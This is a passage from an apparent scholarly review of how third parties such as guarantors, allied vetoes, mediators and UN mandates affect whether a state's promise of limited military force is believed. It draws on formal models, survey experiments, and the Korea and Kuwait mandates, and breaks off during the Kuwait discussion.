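*Should Peacemakers Take Sides?* (Favretto 2009) reaches a related result in a model of major powers that intervene in crises. A power with a strong bias toward one side is more likely to secure a settlement, because everyone expects it to use force to uphold the terms. Disputants doubt that a less biased power would do so. A guarantor of the striking state's restraint would presumably have to favor the target, since a friend of the striking state has little reason to punish it. But a powerful friend willing to fight for the target might have deterred the strike altogether, so the targets that most need a guarantor are the least likely to have one.

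Pauly objects to applying Walter's solution to relations between states. An outside power can stand above the parties to a civil war, as Britain did in Zimbabwe, but no one stands above the states that coerce others. The objection is serious because Walter requires the guarantor to have at least as much force as the side it must deter, and no government clearly has as much as the United States.

The objection rules out a guarantor strong enough to act as a sheriff, but a weaker one can still threaten a useful penalty. In the example above, the guarantor has to threaten an expected loss of 7. It could do this by closing a port or canceling a contract, even if it couldn't win a war. Pauly also notes that weak states sometimes give way to coercers that will remain stronger than they are, so some promises are believable without a guarantor. The objection is strongest when the striking state would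 gain so much from continuing that no trade sanction is likely to outweigh it, as when the target's government is about to fall.

Dwyer (2017), in *Window for Peace*, counts verification, operational support and enforcement as forms of third-party guarantee in civil wars, and argues that a guarantor's interests and capacity shape what it offers. Verification alone adds little to a promise not to bomb, because bombing is easy to detect without it. It helps more if the striking state might continue covertly, through sabotage or cyberattacks, because a guarantor will hesitate to punish a breach it can't prove.

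### The assurance dilemma

In Pauly's assurance dilemma, the steps that make a striking state's threat more credible make its promise to stop less credible. Power alone can produce this trade-off, because a stronger state is more clearly able to hurt the target and faces less restraint afterwards. The promise can also weaken abruptly when a state makes its threat more convincing by giving up some control over whether to carry it out. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the concluding chapter of Pauly's book, suggests that the dilemma may be more severe when the world has only one great power, because no rival can check it.

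Pauly traces the target's doubts to three sources, and a third party can do more about some than others.

The first is insincerity. After Cambodia seized the American ship *Mayaguez* in 1975, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger argued for air strikes even after the crew was free, as a lesson to others. A penalty works well against insincerity because it can deter a government that lied as well as one that changed its mind.

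Demands are harder to resolve when they are entangled, meaning that a state ties them to the same punishment. South Africa's leaders in the 1980s saw little point in conceding on nuclear weapons while they expected sanctions to continue over apartheid. A state can address this by attaching a separate punishment to each demand and lifting it when the target meets that demand. This also gives some evidence that the state is sincere, since its government has to spend political capital to decide which demands matter most.

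Entanglement with other interests and disputes can undo a guarantee even when the guarantor holds the money. In August 2023 Iran agreed to free five American detainees in return for access to $6 billion of its oil revenue, which moved from South Korea to Qatar. Iran released the prisoners. Before Iran had used any of the money, Hamas, which it supports, attacked southern Israel, and Washington pressed Qatar to freeze the funds again. Qatar could oversee the payments, but its interest in the deal did not outweigh American pressure. The agreement was also undone by an issue outside its terms. A promise of limited force runs the same risk if it covers only bombing over enrichment, because the striking state can resume bombing over missiles and deny that it has broken its word. A guarantor should therefore penalize any renewed bombing, whatever reason the striking state gives.

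The third source is loss of control, which includes a government changing its mind because of what the target's concessions reveal. Before Libya gave up its weapons programs in 2003, the United States and Britain shared intelligence with it to show how much they already knew, so that a confession would contain few surprises. Orders can also arrive too late. In 1940 a German commander prepared an air raid to make his threat against Rotterdam more credible. The city surrendered, but his order to call off the raid reached the air base late, and the bombers dropped sixty tons of explosives. No penalty for breaking the promise could have prevented the bombing, since nobody in command chose to break it.

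The trade-off may not be universal. In the doctoral dissertation *Stop or I'll shoot, comply and I won't*, Pauly (2019) proposed that threats and assurances sometimes need different conditions, and that strengthening one does not always weaken the other. The later book makes the dilemma central but allows for threats that lose their force once the target complies. In 1890, for example, a new American tariff law ended Hawaiian sugar's advantage over other foreign sugar and subsidized domestic growers. Many Hawaiian planters came to favor annexation, which would automatically relieve them by making them eligible for the subsidy. With bombing, someone has to decide to stop, and in a coalition several people may be able to decide otherwise.

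### Partners and spoilers

States recruit allies to make their threats more frightening, but each new member may have its own idea of when to stop. Pauly places the members of a coalition on a line from 0 to 1, with the target's preferred bargain near 1. For example, if the numbers are the share of the disputed matter that the target keeps, the leader might accept leaving the target 0.6, while one ally would accept leaving it 0.8 and another wants to leave it only 0.3.

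If the target accepts the leader's terms, the first ally gets more than it asked for and will go along. Pauly calls this kind of ally a partner. Even if a partner has no veto, its presence means betrayal would harm the target less, because it may refuse to join if the leader resumes the punishment. The ally that wants to leave the target only 0.3 is a potential spoiler, and can keep attacking if it has its own aircraft. Israel was a potential spoiler in the talks with Iran over its nuclear program, although it did not take part in them.

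Adding a member can therefore strengthen the threat while weakening the promise. If the target gives the leader a 90 percent chance of keeping its word, and each potential spoiler an independent 20 percent chance of attacking anyway, the chance that all attacks stop is 72 percent with one spoiler and about 58 percent with two. A target that needs at least a two-in-three chance that all attacks will stop should hold back with one spoiler and retaliate with two, even though it trusts the leader equally in both cases.

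The surrender of Fort William Henry in August 1757, during the Seven Years' War, shows how a spoiler can break a promise that the leader meant to keep. The officers of the 2,300-man British garrison agreed terms with the French general, Louis-Joseph de Montcalm, that let their men withdraw to nearby Fort Edward. Warriors from France's Native allies had traveled hundreds of miles to join the campaign, with plunder as their only pay, and they did not accept that the French could sign away what they had earned. They attacked the British columns as they left, causing dozens of casualties. Pauly, drawing on the historian Ian Steele, attributes the violence to a chaotic quarrel between the French and their allies, not to a French plan to deceive the British.

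Montcalm's terms helped to create the spoiler. By letting the garrison leave with its belongings, he took away the reward that had brought his allies to the siege, while they faced no penalty for taking it anyway. Had the French paid them off first, the terms might have held. Pauly's other remedies are to bring potential spoilers into the bargain or shut them out of it. These steps require a leader to give something up, and one who secretly wanted the attacks to continue would have little reason to take them, so the target can treat them as evidence that the leader wants the attacks to stop. The target may learn more from overhearing a leader tell an ally to stop than from any message the leader sends it directly.

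A guarantor has to cover spoilers too. If it threatens only the leader, the leader may restrain its allies to avoid the penalty, but this works only if the allies depend on the leader. A spoiler that flies its own aircraft but gets its bombs from the leader's factories is easier to stop than one that makes its own bombs.

### Vetoes compared with guarantees

If the striking state needs a partner's airfields, the partner can veto a renewed attack by refusing to lend them. This veto has a large practical advantage over a guarantee because the partner only has to withhold consent beforehand, while a guarantor has to punish a powerful state afterward. The striking state also learns the partner's answer before it attacks, so it can't gamble on the partner backing down later.

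But the veto stops the striking state only if that state cannot act without the veto holder, or would lose more than it gained by doing so. In the earlier example, the striking state would gain 10 by continuing and lose 3. If flying from more distant bases raises the loss to 6, it will still continue. The ally's refusal stops it only if the refusal adds at least 7 to the loss. If the ally is 80 percent likely to refuse, the target has an 80 percent chance of safety when the ally's airfields are essential, and none when the striking state can easily replace them.

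Even a veto that doesn't bind has some value. The ally whose airfields save the striking state 3 can demand limits on the campaign worth up to 3 in return for its consent. *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action* (Voeten 2001) presents a consistent result from a formal model of bargaining between a superpower and states with vetoes. The superpower's ability to act alone or with an ally helps it win agreements that the others would otherwise block, but these usually fall short of what it wanted most. A target should read such consent as evidence of narrower aims at that moment, but not as a barrier, because the superpower can still leave the agreement and act alone.

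The number of veto holders matters less than whether the striking state can substitute one for another. Suppose two allies each have an even chance of refusing, independently. If the campaign needs one ally's tanker aircraft and the other's airfields, a single refusal stops it, and the chance of that is 75 percent. If either ally's airfields would do, both must refuse to stop it, and the chance falls to 25 percent.

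A state's dependence on third parties can also be a matter of choice. In *Deterrence and Triangular Coercion*, Lieberman argues that danger to third parties restrains a state only as long as it is unwilling to let them suffer. A state that relies on its neighbors' goodwill while carrying out strikes may decide a month later that victory is worth losing it.

Whether a veto helps the target depends on which decision requires consent. The target benefits from inaction when each new wave of attacks needs an ally's approval, but the veto works against the target when the striking state needs approval to stop. Congress gained the second kind of veto in 2017, when it restricted the president's power to lift certain sanctions on Russia. Pauly recommends that sanctions expire unless governments renew them. A mandate to use force can expire in the same way, so that those who want to continue have to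 win the votes to renew it.

Consent is also hard to take back. An ally can close its airfields in the second week, but it can't recover the bombs it supplied in the first, so it keeps more control if it delivers them in small batches. As the striking state finds replacements for what the ally provides, a guarantee must supply more of the incentive to stop. The striking state weighs the loss of the ally's support together with the guarantor's expected penalty. If closing the airfields raises the striking state's losses from 3 to 6, a penalty of 20 needs to be only 20 percent likely, down from 35 percent, to make stopping the better choice.

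## Statistics and survey experiments: what has been measured

Formal models show how an outsider could make a promise of limited force believable, but not how often this happens. Researchers have looked for evidence in statistical studies, which compare how long peace lasted after wars that ended with and without outside help. They have also run survey experiments, which give randomly assigned groups descriptions of an imaginary crisis that differ in one detail, then compare the groups' answers. Some of this work comes close to measuring belief in a promise of limited force, but none of it directly tests an outsider's effect on that belief.

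### Guarantors in civil wars

Guarantors have their best record in civil wars. Walter found that between 1940 and 1990, 55 percent of wars between states ended in a negotiated settlement, compared with only 20 percent of civil wars. Combatants held formal talks in 17 of the 41 civil wars, and nearly all of those talks reached at least a draft ceasefire. The talks always succeeded if an outsider agreed to enforce the terms, whatever the combatants' goals, ideology or ethnicity.

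This perfect record rests on no more than about eight settlements enforced by outsiders, since 20 percent of 41 is about eight. If guarantees worked only 70 percent of the time, eight in a row would still succeed about 6 percent of the time. Walter's figures show that guarantors and settlements are associated, but there are too few cases to show that guarantees never fail.

Outsiders also choose which wars to enter. Dwyer examined civil conflicts from 1989 to 2014 and found that a government or organization is more likely to offer a guarantee if it thinks the combatants already prefer a settlement to more fighting. Some of those wars might have ended without a guarantee, so the guarantor may get credit for peace that the combatants already wanted. A state asked to guarantee a promise of limited force would have a similar reason to pick easy cases, since it risks least by vouching for an attacker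 it already expects to stop.

The type of guarantee probably matters too. In two of Dwyer's examples, Angola in 1991 and Mozambique in 1992, the combatants signed comprehensive agreements and the UN promised to monitor their demobilization. Mozambique had about twenty years of peace, while Angola went back to war. Angola shows that an outsider's presence and a detailed treaty may not be enough, though it doesn't contradict Walter, whose claim concerns enforcement.

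### Peacekeepers and the selection problem

*Interstate Peacekeeping* (Fortna 2004) reports that monitors or peacekeepers went to almost three-quarters of the pairs of states that had fought each other since the Second World War. Another war eventually broke out in over half of these cases. War was much more likely to resume than where no monitors or peacekeepers went, so at first outsiders seem to make things worse after wars between states.

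Peacekeepers probably go where peace is most fragile, so a raw comparison of ceasefires with and without them can be misleading. Suppose there are 100 hard ceasefires, of which 80 percent would collapse without help, and 100 easy ones, of which 20 percent would. Peacekeepers cut both risks by a quarter, to 60 and 15 percent, but they have enough troops for only 100 ceasefires. If they go to all the hard ones, 60 percent of the ceasefires with peacekeepers collapse, compared with 20 percent of those without, even though peacekeepers reduce the risk wherever they go.

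| Where the peacekeepers go | War resumes with peacekeepers | War resumes without them |
|---|---|---|
| 80 hard cases and 20 easy ones | 51% | 32% |
| 20 hard cases and 80 easy ones | 24% | 68% |

The peacekeepers are equally effective in both rows, but they appear to cause wars in the top row and to prevent almost two-thirds of them in the bottom row.

Fortna deals with this by using duration analysis to compare ceasefires that faced similar risks. The method estimates how likely a peace that has lasted so far is to break down next, given the circumstances in which it began. Once Fortna allows for those circumstances, the result reverses, and peacekeeping significantly improves the chance that peace will last.

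Several earlier studies had found no benefit or even harm, and Fortna explains how selection could have biased their results. Suzanne Werner found that third-party enforcement, including peacekeeping, was associated with a higher risk of renewed war, but noted that outsiders may be more likely to guarantee a peace when it is most precarious. Ernst Haas rated UN military operations as almost always successful, but he scored success only for disputes referred to an international organization, which left nothing to compare them with.

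As with peacekeepers, it matters whether formal guarantees tend to follow the hardest wars or the easiest. Fortna's *Peace Time* finds that states usually invest more in peace when it is harder to achieve, and that strong ceasefire agreements still markedly reduce the risk of another war. These agreements can include demilitarized zones, commissions to settle disputes, peacekeepers and outside guarantees. If the hardest cases get the most help, any difficulty the statistics miss should make that help look less effective than it is. Fortna's finding is therefore more convincing than a similar one would be in civil wars, where guarantors may be choosing combatants who are ready to settle.

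The finding is harder to apply to a limited strike. Fortna argues that lightly armed peacekeepers prevent wars by making surprise attacks harder, reassuring each side about the other's intentions, and stopping skirmishes from growing. Most of this depends on two armies facing each other across a line, and peacekeepers on a border can't get between a bomber and an enrichment plant. They could still help in a dispute about who broke a ceasefire. A state that wants to resume its strikes has reason to claim that the target provoked it, and Fortna describes monitors as neutral referees who can check such claims.

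Later research has supported the case for peacekeeping, although UN forces now go mostly to conflicts where the fighting hasn't stopped. A review of this work in *The United Nations After 75* (Mahmood, Beardsley and colleagues, 2022) concludes that peacekeepers are effective both at managing hostilities and at keeping the peace afterwards.

### Mediation and outside pressure

Mediators have a weaker long-term record than peacekeepers. Jonathan Wilkenfeld and Michael Brecher found that UN involvement made an international crisis more likely to end in an agreement, but did not change the parties' chance of another crisis within five years. Fortna objects that the UN tends to enter the most serious crises and that Wilkenfeld and Brecher do not account for this when they estimate recurrence. If these crises were more likely than others to recur, an equal rate of recurrence could mean the UN had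 helped.

In *The Mediation Dilemma* (2011), Kyle Beardsley finds that mediated settlements tend to hold better at first and to weaken later. A mediator can offer aid, apply pressure or give leaders political cover for a concession, but these incentives fade once the mediator turns to other problems. The two sides are then left with terms they might not have accepted on their own.

This should not discourage a target under attack as much, because it worries most about the immediate danger. During a mediated pause it can disperse its missiles and repair its air defenses, which makes the striking state less tempted to resume. But a striking state that foresees this may be less willing to pause.

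Pressure to stop fighting can also produce a fragile peace. If a belligerent thinks more war would bring better terms, a ceasefire imposed from outside leaves it with a reason to fight again. In wars between states, ceasefires brought about by third-party pressure have been significantly more likely to fail. Ceasefires have lasted longer after wars with consistent battlefield results, perhaps because both sides had learned what more fighting would bring. Since 1945, talks led by third parties have been much weaker predictors of a war's end than talks launched by the belligerents. Selection probably explains some of that difference, because belligerents who start talks themselves are more likely to want the war to end.

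The kind of outside pressure seems to affect how long a ceasefire lasts. *Third-Party Pressure for Peace* (Pechenkina 2020) covers every case of outside pressure for peace in a sample of ceasefires that began between 1914 and 2001. Diplomatic pressure was associated with ceasefire breakdown, economic pressure had no long-run effect, and military pressure was associated with longer peace. The results held when Pechenkina matched each ceasefire that followed outside pressure with the most similar one that did not. Matching reduces the selection problem but can't remove differences that nobody recorded.

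These results cast some doubt on the idea that a modest penalty can deter as well as a large one if it is more likely to be imposed. Outsiders have often used trade and aid penalties because they are cheap to impose, and Pechenkina finds no lasting benefit from them. However, most of the economic pressure in the data came together with diplomatic sanctions, so its separate effect is hard to judge. Pressure to accept a ceasefire also differs from an automatic penalty for breaking one. A fund that the striking state would lose if it bombed again might work better than sanctions that end when the shooting stops.

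All these studies count a new war or crisis as a failure whoever starts it, which is a bigger limitation for studying promises of limited force than for studying peace in general. If the target holds back under bombing, then rearms and attacks two years later, that counts as a failure even though the striking state kept its promise. Studies of how long ceasefires last also miss promises broken before any ceasefire, such as when the striking state widens its campaign.

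### What makes an assurance believable

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, measured belief in an assurance directly. In March 2018 they asked 1,028 Americans to imagine advising their government in a crisis set in 2025. In the scenario, China demands that the United States recognize its claim to the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers and China calls the Diaoyu. China promises peaceful relations, but threatens to harass American forces in the East China Sea if Washington refuses.

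The researchers varied two details at random. Some respondents read that China was militarily superior in the region, and others that the United States was. Some also read that China had kept a 2020 agreement with Vietnam to divide another group of islands, and others that it had since pressed Vietnam for more. All of them then estimated how likely China was to contest the American military presence, both if the United States gave in and if it refused.

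| Detail in the scenario | Belief in China's promise (0 to 4) | Belief in China's threat (0 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| China is militarily superior | down 0.18 | up 0.40 |
| China kept its agreement with Vietnam | up 0.34 | no clear change |

The first row supports part of Pauly's assurance dilemma, since power made the threat more believable and the promise less so. The second row suggests a way around the dilemma, because a record of restraint strengthened the promise without weakening the threat. Respondents who read about this record were also about 13 percent less willing to resist China's demand.

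The good record had a real but small effect on belief. If the five possible answers are treated as evenly spaced from no chance to certainty, it raised the average belief that China would stop from about 43 percent to about 52 percent. A target that needed that chance to be above two in three would still resist. But respondents had read about only one earlier agreement, and a longer record might have persuaded more of them.

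China's superiority made respondents less willing to resist overall, because it increased their fear of the threat more than their doubts about the promise. Cebul and colleagues separated the two effects statistically and found that the doubts alone made people more willing to resist. This finding is less secure than the rest of the experiment, because the researchers assigned the military balance at random but could not assign people's beliefs. They also suggest that more power could backfire for a state whose threats everyone already believes, since it would add little to the threat while still making the promise less credible. The United States may often be in that position when it faces weaker adversaries.

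The experiment's scenario contained no mandate, mediator or guarantor. Cebul and colleagues list alliances and international institutions among the factors that might affect belief in an assurance, but leave them to future research. Outsiders might help by documenting how a state behaved after earlier bargains, but the experiment didn't test whether people would believe them.

There is some indirect evidence about real targets. Cebul and colleagues describe a statistical study by Todd Sechser of coercive demands between states. Targets were more likely to resist a challenger that was nearby, could project power, or had been aggressive toward them before. These traits all make further demands more likely, so the pattern fits the idea that targets resist because they doubt the challenger's promise to stop making demands. Sechser acknowledges that the data can't prove this, because they record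 governments' actions but not their beliefs.

### Council approval and support for war

Most other surveys ask whether people support a military operation. The answers matter to a target because public support affects how easily the striking state can start a campaign, recruit allies and continue fighting.

In 2004, Terrence Chapman and Dan Reiter published an early study of Security Council support and the American president's approval rating, using polls from military disputes between 1945 and 2001. The president's rating rose by as much as nine points more when the Council supported the American action. This finding has a selection problem, because a president is more likely to seek and win the Council's support for a war with a good case behind it, and such a war might have been popular anyway.

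Experiments avoid that problem by assigning approval at random. In a telephone survey of Americans by Joseph Grieco, Christopher Gelpi and colleagues (2011), approval by both NATO and the Security Council raised support by about 24 to 27 percentage points. Because the two bodies always approved together in the survey, the result can't show which one people cared about.

In *Social Cues*, Chu (2025) separated them in surveys about American intervention to protect civilians in a foreign civil war. The table shows how much support for intervention changed when the named body approved, compared with a similar scenario in which it did not.

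| Who answered | Who approved | Change in support |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 Americans | NATO, with the Council opposed | up 26 points |
| 1,000 Americans | The Council, with NATO already in favor | up 4 points, possibly by chance |
| 7,852 Japanese | NATO, with the Council opposed | up about 16 points |
| 7,852 Japanese | The Council, with NATO opposed | up about 7 points |
| 1,839 Egyptians | NATO or the Council | no clear change |
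| 1,839 Egyptians | The Arab League | up almost 6 points |

In 2023 Chu also asked 103 members of the British Parliament to choose between an intervention that only NATO approved and one that only the Council approved. Forty-seven percent preferred NATO's approval, and 21 percent preferred the Council's.

Thompson and Chapman would expect the Council to have more influence than NATO, because its members are more diverse and some are harder to persuade. Chu argues that people instead follow groups they identify with. In the Japanese survey, respondents did see the Council as more diverse and harder to win over than NATO, but those who saw an organization this way were not clearly more influenced by its approval. The Council's approval also did little to reassure skeptics. Among respondents who thought the United States used force unwisely, it raised support by only 2 or 3 points, compared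 with 14 for NATO's approval.

*Social Cues*, in an earlier draft (Chu 2023), cites experiments by Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz as evidence that approval can change people's views of a policy without changing their beliefs about the merits of a war. It also cites a critique by Hainmueller, Mummolo and Xu (2019) of the statistical evidence that an institution's membership affects how persuasive the institution is.

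These results weaken the informational theories as accounts of public opinion, but governments follow the Council more closely than citizens do and may still learn from its votes. In Chu's American survey, fewer than a quarter of respondents identified the Council as the only listed body that could legally authorize force. The British legislators knew more, but Chu asked them which intervention they would support. Someone can prefer an intervention backed by NATO and still learn more about the attacker's aims from a Chinese vote.

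The Egyptian result may be the most useful one for understanding a target. Egyptians were judging an American operation from outside the Western alliance, and only an organization of Arab states affected their support. This fits Kydd's argument that a listener should give most weight to a mediator who would mind seeing the listener deceived. A target's public might likewise respond more to a regional body it belongs to than to the Security Council. The effect was small, though, and the survey measured support for a humanitarian war, not whether Egyptians expected the United States to stop.

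#### Refused votes

Refusals are a better test of whether people draw inferences from a vote. Tago and Ikeda (2015) told Japanese respondents about an American military action under one of four conditions: the Council approved it unanimously, approved it over some opposition, failed to approve it because Russia and China vetoed it, or was never asked by the United States. Support was lowest when the United States never asked, and about the same in the other three cases. Tago and Ikeda concluded that people reward a government for trying. Chu suggests instead that respondents cared about the support of democratic allies and discounted the Russian and Chinese vetoes.

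Both readings fit the earlier point that a hard-liner's refusal is weak evidence. A veto by an ally of the striking state should matter much more, and online experiments have found that it does. An ally's unexpected veto reduces public support and changes people's views of whether the operation is legitimate and legal. It does not change their estimates of cost, casualties or duration, so people seem to learn that something is wrong with the war without expecting it to go differently.

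#### Joining a coalition

Approval also affects whether allies' citizens want to take part. In *Validating Threat*, Recchia and Chu (2021) ran experiments in three countries on joining military coalitions against terrorists, and found that approval by an international organization consistently raised support. The African Union's approval had about as much effect as the UN's. Some scholars had argued that approval adds little in such cases because the public already supports action against a threatening opponent. Recchia and Chu expected it to matter because citizens may doubt whether their leaders are describing the threat honestly.

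No comparable experiment seems to exist on coalitions against weapons programs. The same reasoning could apply, because leaders who want to bomb a laboratory also ask the public to trust secret intelligence about a threat. But terrorists are an unusual target, because few citizens would ask whether a campaign against them might turn into an attempt to overthrow a government.

Approval that brings in more allies has opposing effects on whether the target believes the striking state's promise of limited force. The promise is easier to believe because the new allies may leave if the state exceeds its mandate, but harder to believe because they make the state stronger until then. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

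The striking state's own public could also punish a broken promise. Cebul and colleagues cite research by Levy and co-authors (2015), who found that leaders lose standing at home when they promise to stay out of a conflict and then enter it. A leader who promises a single strike and then orders a longer campaign might suffer a similar loss. The loss could be smaller, however, because the public may rally behind a war already under way, and retaliation by the target would give the leader an excuse.

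### Who answered the questions

Most respondents in these surveys live in the striking state or in countries allied with it. Busby, Kafura and colleagues (2020), in *Multilateralism and the Use of Force*, ran an experiment on multilateral approval with American foreign policy elites because earlier studies had given them little attention. Grieco, Matsumura and Tago (2020), in *Unpacking the Cues*, ran an experiment with the general public about a hypothetical intervention by the Trump administration.

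*A Matter of Principle* (Dill, Myers and Schubiger 2026), the newest large experiment, again asked Americans about an American intervention. Its 3,360 respondents judged ten versions of a mission to rescue a minority in a fictional country from ethnic cleansing. The consent of the people to be rescued raised support about as much as a better chance of success did, and it still raised support when the mission was expected to cost nothing. But their consent does not show whether the government under attack would believe that the mission would end with the rescue.

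Only Cebul and colleagues put respondents in the target's place, and those respondents were citizens of a superpower answering an online survey about islands that another country administers. A government under bombardment has more information, more to lose and less time. It isn't obvious which way these differences would shift its beliefs. Experienced leaders may think further ahead than the public and worry more about the next demand, or fear of the next raid may make them accept a promise they distrust.

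### The missing study

Peace between states tends to last longer when outsiders commit people or binding terms to it. Longer peace follows less reliably when they only urge the parties to stop fighting. Outside approval can make a war more popular among the striking state's citizens and allies. Whether a target believes a promise to stop probably depends on the striking state's power and past conduct. The war data and the surveys don't show that a mandate, a mediator or a guarantor changes that belief, or that strikes are more likely to stay limited when one is present.

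Testing the last point would require a dataset of strikes in which the attacking state announced limited aims. For each strike, researchers would record what the attacker promised, whether the target held back, and whether the attacks went beyond the announced aims within a month or a year. They would code mandates, allied vetoes, intermediaries and guarantors separately. They would also include strikes for which the attacker sought approval and failed to get it, because otherwise the data would contain only cases that an outsider was willing to endorse.

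When an outsider got involved would matter as much as its role. A mediator who arrives on the tenth day can only help in a campaign that has lasted ten days, so a simple comparison would link mediators to long campaigns. A guarantor who signs after the bombing has stopped would look successful because the bombing had already ended. Researchers would have to compare campaigns that had reached the same day and the same level of violence, some with an outsider involved by then and some without.

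There may be too few cases to detect anything but a large effect. Suppose 60 percent of strikes stay limited without a third party and 75 percent do with one. Researchers would need about 150 strikes of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. If a third party raised the share from 50 to 90 percent, about 17 of each would be enough. Splitting the cases among four types of third party would increase the number needed.

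A survey could add evidence sooner. Researchers could repeat the Senkaku experiment, replacing the demand for islands with a limited air strike, and randomly vary whether the Security Council has set an end date, an ally has refused the use of its airfields, a mediator has vouched for the promise, or a guarantor has put money at risk. The most informative respondents would be officials and citizens in countries that have reason to fear such a strike.

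## UN mandates in practice: Korea, Kuwait, Iraq and Libya

Statistics can't yet show whether a UN mandate keeps a war limited, but past wars show what governments did with a mandate once they were winning. For Korea in 1950, Kuwait in 1990 and Libya in 2011, the Security Council permitted force for purposes short of overthrowing the target's government. In Korea and Libya, the states fighting under the mandate later sought to remove that government anyway. In the Kuwait war they stopped without doing so, but in 2003 the United States and Britain used the same mandate to justify invading Iraq.

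| Resolution | For, against, abstaining | Purpose | Explicit limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83 (Korea, June 1950) | 7–1–0 | Repel the attack on South Korea; restore peace and security in the area | None |
| 376(V) (Korea, October 1950) | 47–5–7, in the General Assembly | Stability throughout Korea; an elected government for the whole country | Troops to stay only as long as those goals require |
| 678 (Kuwait, November 1990) | 12–2–1 | Free Kuwait; restore peace and security in the area | No force until January 15, 1991, had passed |
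| 1973 (Libya, March 2011) | 10–0–5 | Protect civilians; enforce a no-fly zone | No foreign occupation force |

None of the four had an end date.

### Korea: a purpose that grew

When North Korea invaded South Korea on June 25, 1950, the Soviet Union was boycotting the Security Council over who should represent China, so it cast no veto. The Council called on North Korea to withdraw to the 38th parallel, the line between the two states. Two days later it recommended that UN members help South Korea "repel the armed attack" and "restore international peace and security in the area". In July it asked them to put their forces under an American commander, and asked the United States to report "as appropriate".

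UN forces would have repelled the attack once the invaders were back behind the parallel, but the goal of restoring security had no such clear end point. At first, American officials publicly favored the narrow reading. In his June 29 speech, *Act of Aggression in Korea*, Secretary of State Acheson (1950) described the intervention as "solely for the purpose of restoring" South Korea to its position before the invasion. A North Korean leader who believed this could expect to keep his country even if he lost the war.

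The military means widened almost at once. *The United States and the United Nations React*, an army history on the site Korean War Online, records that the first orders allowed attacks only south of the parallel. On June 30 the White House announced air strikes in the north and a blockade of the whole coast. These steps were consistent with the narrow aim, because bombing supply lines in the north also helps push an army out of the south. The assurance weakened two weeks later, when a reporter asked President Truman whether the fighting would go beyond the parallel and he replied that he would decide when he had to. In a telegram the next day, Acheson (1950) warned against any public discussion of the question, to keep Washington's options open.

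American officials were considering the wider aim of unifying Korea well before they were winning. In August, when UN forces held only the southeast corner of the peninsula, two State Department officials, Allison and Emmerson (1950), described the war in *U.S. Courses of Action in Korea* as the first chance to take territory back from the Soviet bloc, but noted that the Council had not expressly authorized force to unify Korea. In early September, the National Security Council staff drew the legal line more precisely in *United States Courses of Action With Respect to Korea* (Lay 1950). UN forces could fight north of the parallel to make the invaders withdraw or to defeat them, but unifying the country by force was "not clearly authorized", so the United States would first need UN approval.

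The wider aim therefore existed before battlefield success made it practical. Even with complete access to American files in August, North Korea could not have learned where the war would stop, because Washington had not decided.

On September 15 American troops landed at Inchon, far behind the front, and the North Korean army in the south collapsed. South Korean troops crossed the parallel around October 1. The Soviet delegate had returned to the Council by then and could veto any new authorization, so Washington and its partners turned to the General Assembly, which has no veto but can only recommend. On October 7 the Assembly passed *The problem of the independence of Korea* (1950) by a large majority. The resolution recommended steps to ensure stability "throughout Korea" and elections for a single government. It also recommended that UN forces not remain in any part of Korea except as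 far as those goals required.

The clause about remaining ties the troops' departure to unification, so although it looks like a limit, it allows them to stay in the north until somebody has unified the country. No paragraph contained an express instruction to cross the parallel. In the UN General Assembly's *294th Plenary Meeting* (1950), India's delegate, Benegal Rau, objected that many people took the clause as implied permission to enter North Korea and stay indefinitely, and said India feared that this would prolong North Korean resistance. Rau proposed that before UN forces went any further, the Assembly declare its goals and call on North Korea to stop fighting by a fixed date, which would have given North Korea a condition it could meet.

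The Greek delegate defended the resolution by arguing that if UN forces left as soon as the shooting stopped, they would restore the situation that had made the invasion possible. The argument is reasonable, and it shows how a purpose such as "security" expands. Anyone who believes that the enemy's government is the source of the danger can conclude that peace requires removing it. Governments used the same argument about Iraq in 2003 and Libya in 2011.

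North Korea had no chance to ask what the resolution meant. According to the UN General Assembly's *292nd Plenary Meeting* (1950), delegates voted 41 to 6 against inviting either Korean government to speak in the full Assembly, although a committee had already heard South Korea's representative. American troops crossed the parallel within days of the vote and entered Pyongyang, the northern capital, on October 19.

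The Soviet Union could block new Security Council resolutions but could not repeal the old ones, because the United States would have vetoed the repeal. The General Assembly could have refused its approval, and that might have mattered, since Lay's paper treated UN approval as a prerequisite and unification as unfeasible without it. But Washington could count on most of the votes in the Assembly, and it asked only after South Korean troops had crossed the 38th parallel. North Korea could learn little about American aims from the approval of members who were likely to say yes anyway.

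### Kuwait: the halt before Baghdad

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and the Council demanded in resolution 660 that it withdraw. In resolution 678 the Council authorized the states cooperating with Kuwait to use "all necessary means", its usual phrase for force, unless Iraq had complied by January 15, 1991. They could use force to uphold resolution 660 and later related resolutions, and "to restore international peace and security in the area", the phrase the Council had used for Korea.

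Iraq's leaders could infer from the UN mandate that leaving Kuwait before the deadline would remove the legal ground for an attack, but not how far a war would go once it began. The mandate's first purpose, getting Iraq out of Kuwait, was mostly complete when the last Iraqi soldier left. The second, restoring peace and security in the area, could cover disarming Iraq, or even removing Saddam Hussein if the region could not be safe while he ruled.

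On January 9, Secretary of State James Baker told the Iraqi foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, that the United States would seek to end the regime if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons, which implied that the regime could otherwise survive. President Bush's secret war directive, National Security Directive 54, was largely consistent with Baker's threat. Its aims included freeing Kuwait, destroying Iraq's unconventional weapons and breaking the Republican Guard, Saddam's best troops. It made replacing Iraq's leaders an aim only if Iraq used unconventional weapons, supported terrorism against the coalition or destroyed Kuwait's oil fields.

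For more than five weeks, the coalition bombed targets all over Iraq, including Baghdad's power supply and government buildings. Its ground offensive then lasted a hundred hours and took American troops deep into southern Iraq. Bush ordered a halt on February 28, when some of them were about 150 miles from Baghdad.

In their memoir *A World Transformed* (1998), Bush and Brent Scowcroft, his national security adviser, wrote that they stopped because going on to Baghdad would have exceeded the UN mandate and spoiled the precedent they hoped to set for resisting aggression. They also wrote that the Arab members would have left the coalition and the United States would have had to occupy and govern Iraq. Colin Powell, then the country's top military officer, added in his own memoir that Washington wanted Iraq to stay strong enough to balance Iran.

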